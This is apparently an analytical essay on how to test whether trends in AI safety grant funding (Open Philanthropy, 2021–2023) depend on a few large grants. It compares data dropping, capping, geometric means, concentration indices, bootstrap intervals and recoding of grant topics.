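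Economists using this test often consider dropping 1 percent of the data. One percent of 47 grants is less than one grant, so for grant data it's better to report the number of grants dropped than the percentage.

The shortcut also works for a straight line fitted to yearly totals, because each grant adds a fixed amount to the slope. It fails when each grant is a separate data point, as in the regression of grant size on date in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*. Removing one grant then moves the fitted line, which changes the influence of all the others.

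*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows how approximations can fail in such regressions. In one example, 1,000 points followed a falling line with a slope of −0.99, but adding ten distant points changed the overall slope to 0.52. Methods that add up each point's separate effect failed to identify the ten, because dropping only one of them changed the line little while the other nine remained. A greedy method, which drops the most influential point, refits the line and repeats, found all ten. When it used each point's exact effect, it was also the only kind of method that never failed in the paper's tests on realistic data. Two very large grants awarded in the same month could similarly hide each other's influence. With only 107 grants, refitting the line after each removal takes almost no time, so an analyst has little reason to use the faster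 approximations. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026), a study of educational data, also warns that the original approximation becomes unstable with few data points.

A trend that reverses when a few grants are removed isn't necessarily wrong, and the data may contain no outliers. Broderick and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to a signal that is weak relative to the noise in the data. The assumed fall from 2021 to 2022 is only $8.0 million, so it would also reverse if either the CHAI grant or the Redwood row were removed, though neither is extraordinary for this funder.

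Analysts can also check whether the largest grant is unusually influential. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) develops a formal test for regressions, which compares the influence of a set of observations with the extreme values expected by chance. For yearly totals, the lognormal model gives a rough answer. At σ = 1.5, it is ordinary for the largest of 47 rows to make up 20 percent of the total.

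### Treating both years equally

Searching for the smallest set of grants whose removal reverses a trend means removing grants only from the year that helps to reverse it. This is appropriate for a worst case, but it gives a biased estimate of the trend. If two years had the same 47 grants, removing the largest from the first year alone would make funding appear to rise by 25 percent. An analyst who notices a peak and removes only the grant behind it makes the same mistake.

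The next table applies the same treatment to every year. The 2023 figures are upper limits, because that year may have had larger grants than the five known ones.

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 80.3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| Largest row removed from each year | 41.4 | 57.8 | at most 39.1 |
| Three largest removed from each year | 20.0 | 33.8 | at most 29.8 |
| Every row capped at $10 million | 49.4 | 63.8 | at most 46.0 |
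| Every row capped at $5 million | 32.0 | 48.7 | at most 43.8 |

The fall from 2021 to 2022 becomes a large rise under all four treatments. The same reversal occurs if the other 2021 grants totaled anywhere from $4 million to $25 million, rather than the assumed $12 million.

Funding still falls from 2022 to 2023 in all four tests, though the fall may be as small as 12 percent with three rows removed from each year. It shrinks that much mostly because the alignment projects are treated as one grant. If the 24 awards are counted separately, removing the three largest grants from each year leaves $43.1 million in 2022 and at most $29.8 million in 2023, a fall of at least 31 percent. The decline therefore probably involved many grantees.

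Equal treatment is harder to define when one year has ten grants and the other has 100. Removing one grant from each takes away 10 percent of the first year's grants and 1 percent of the second's. The analyst should test the trend both ways, removing the same number of grants from each year and then the same percentage, and be suspicious of a trend that appears in only one of the tests.

### Capping

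Capping keeps every grant in the total but replaces each amount above a limit with the limit itself. A $5 million limit reduces four amounts in the 2022 list and lowers the total by a third, from $72.3 million to $48.7 million. The MIT grant still counts, but no more than any other grant of at least $5 million.

The method's weakness is its arbitrary limit. From 2022 to 2023, capped funding fell by at least 28 percent with a $10 million limit and by at least 10 percent with a $5 million limit. With a $2 million limit, the total is $33.1 million for 2022 and at most $34.3 million for 2023, so the known grants are not enough to tell whether capped funding fell. An analyst should choose the limit before looking at the results, use it for every year and show the results for at least one other limit.

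Small revisions to the grant list have little effect on the capped total. For example, the grant to the Center for a New American Security now exceeds $5 million, so a newer copy of the list would have five capped rows instead of four, but this adds less than $0.2 million to the total.

Capping can also hide a real change. If a funder replaces ten grants of $1 million with two of $10 million, its support doubles from $10 million to $20 million, but with each grant capped at $5 million, the total stays at $10 million. This makes capping a poor test for 2026, when Coefficient Giving deliberately began to make much larger grants. Reducing extreme values also doesn't always make a conclusion more stable. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers from the outcome data of a cash transfer study did not necessarily make the results less sensitive to dropping observations.

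### Comparing years on a log scale

On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so doubling a $100,000 grant counts as much as doubling a $10 million one. To compare years on this scale, the analyst averages the logarithms of each year's grants and converts the average back into dollars, which gives the geometric mean.

For the 2022 list, the geometric mean is $378,000, much closer to the median ($309,000) than to the ordinary mean ($1.54 million). Removing the largest row lowers the geometric mean by 8 percent and the ordinary mean by 18 percent. A log scale suits these data because the grant sizes are roughly lognormal.

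The logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.67, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about $230,000 to $620,000 for the geometric mean. If two years each had 47 grants with this much variation, the typical grant would have to double or halve before the difference clearly exceeded chance.

A log scale gives small grants a lot of influence. Removing the smallest grant, $28,320 to OpenMined for research on privacy technology and AI safety, raises the geometric mean by 6 percent, almost as large an effect as removing $14.5 million of alignment projects. The geometric mean also doesn't measure total funding, since it stays the same if the funder makes twice as many grants of similar sizes.

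Some analysts instead plot the yearly totals on a logarithmic axis. This makes peaks look lower but leaves them in the data, and it can't show a year without grants because zero has no logarithm.

### The concentration index

The concentration index is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the grants' squared shares of the total. It is 1 if one grant supplies all the money and 1/N if there are N equal grants. For the 2022 list it is 0.112, and its inverse is 9.0, so the 47 rows are about as concentrated as nine equal grants. The three largest rows account for 86 percent of the index.

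The effective number depends somewhat on how the analyst groups the money. Counting the alignment projects as 24 equal awards raises it from 9.0 to 13.6. Even that may be too low, since the $1.84 million row for the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship covers a whole class of fellows. Combining rows for the same organisation lowers the effective number only slightly, from 9.0 to 8.7. BERI then has the sixth-largest share, with seven grants totalling $4.6 million.

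The square root of the index estimates the relative noise in the yearly total, which is 33 percent here. That is probably too low, as are other estimates from a single year. A lognormal distribution with the same spread as the 2022 list gives an effective number of about three grants and noise of 59 percent. Adding one more grant the size of CSET's $55 million grant in 2019 would have cut the 2022 list's effective number to 4.5.

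The index can't show whether funding rose or fell, because two years can have the same index even if one year's total is ten times the other's. It can only indicate how cautiously to read a change found by other means.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap resamples the data to estimate how much a result might vary. For the 2022 list, a computer draws 47 rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and adds up their amounts. Some rows appear several times and others not at all. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the totals form an interval.

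The standard deviation of the resampled totals can be calculated directly and is $21.7 million. The interval, adjusted for the skew in these totals, runs from roughly $35 million to $119 million. This range includes the 2023 total of $46 million, so the bootstrap gives no strong evidence that the fall was more than chance.

The interval becomes unreliable when one grant dominates. Any given grant is absent from 36 percent of the resamples, appears once in 37 percent and appears at least twice in the rest. In 2019, CSET's grant made up about $55 million of an estimated $65 million, so the resampled totals would cluster near $10 million, $65 million, $120 million and $175 million. The interval would cover almost that whole range, mostly because the number of times CSET's grant is drawn varies between resamples.

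Resampling also never produces a grant larger than the largest on the list. A bootstrap based on any year before 2026 could not have produced a $160 million grant like Resolution's. For heavy-tailed data, the upper end of the interval is therefore likely to be too low.

Resampling grants also assumes that they are independent draws from one distribution, but funders plan budgets and renewals together. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), a study of chatbot rankings, points out that bootstrap intervals need this assumption and tests that drop data do not. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary across samples, while dropping data shows whether a few observations drive the result in the existing sample, so a result can pass one test and fail the other.

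### Moving one large grant to another topic

A topic series can also depend on how one grant is classified. For example, people have disagreed about whether the MIT grant was for AI safety at all. In a reply to *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about MIT's funding, one reader objected that the grants were for modelling the trends and impacts of AI and computing. The reader considered this work important for reducing AI risk but "somewhat upstream" of it.

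Eight rows of the 2022 list are clearly for AI policy or governance, and they total $11.1 million. An analyst might also count the MIT grant as governance, because research on AI's economic impact is useful mainly to policymakers. The governance total would then more than double to $24.4 million, and funding for everything else would fall by 22 percent. Moving the four smallest governance rows to another topic would lower the governance total by only 8 percent.

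Including or excluding MIT's grants can also reverse a trend. If governance funding without them was $12 million in 2023, it rose by 8 percent from 2022. With them included in both years, it fell by 39 percent, from $24.4 million to $14.9 million. Both comparisons treat the two years alike, so equal treatment doesn't prevent the reversal.

The alignment projects matter more for narrow topics. Going by titles alone, the 2022 list has two interpretability grants, worth $0.6 million together. Six of the 24 recipients on Open Philanthropy's latest list are under interpretability. If those six received a quarter of the original $14.5 million, total interpretability funding was $4.2 million, almost seven times as much.

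Removing grants doesn't show whether a trend depends on how the grants were coded. *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, a 2026 paper on causal inference, similarly distinguishes results that depend on a few observations from those that depend on the analyst's choices. In one set of its simulations, a few observations supported most of the conclusion, but in 95.8 percent of runs the effect stayed statistically distinguishable from zero under every alternative analysis. In another set, the conclusion held when data were removed but not when the method changed. A topic series can be fragile in either way, so an analyst should also recode at least the largest ambiguous grants and report how the trend changes.

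### Are the large grants the signal?

The main objection to removing or capping large grants is that they reflect real decisions, and probably the ones the funder considered most carefully. Open Philanthropy almost certainly thought harder about giving $13.3 million to MIT than about giving $28,320 to OpenMined. If a funder puts half its money for a topic into one organisation, that grant may be the best available evidence of its priorities, and a trend calculated without the grant leaves that evidence out.

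The objection is a good reason not to present a trimmed or capped total as what the funder spent. But the tests are still useful when the money was real and important, because they show how many decisions a trend depends on, which affects how to explain it. The fall from 2021 to 2022 depends on one grant, which gave CSET three years of support, so the funder had little reason to make another like it in 2022. The 2023 fall involved many more grantees, so a shortage of grantmaking staff or a lower opinion of the research is a more plausible explanation.

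The number of decisions also matters for predictions. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep results that depend on a few observations but regard them as less likely to hold for somewhat different populations. Readers of grant data usually want to apply the result to the following year, when the funder will face different opportunities. Twenty separate decisions to support a topic are better evidence that the support will continue than one decision of the same total value, unless all twenty came from a single call for proposals.

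A funder may make a large grant because of its topic or mainly to back a particular director. The analyst has to read the funder's reasons for the grant to tell which, because no calculation on the grant list can show it.
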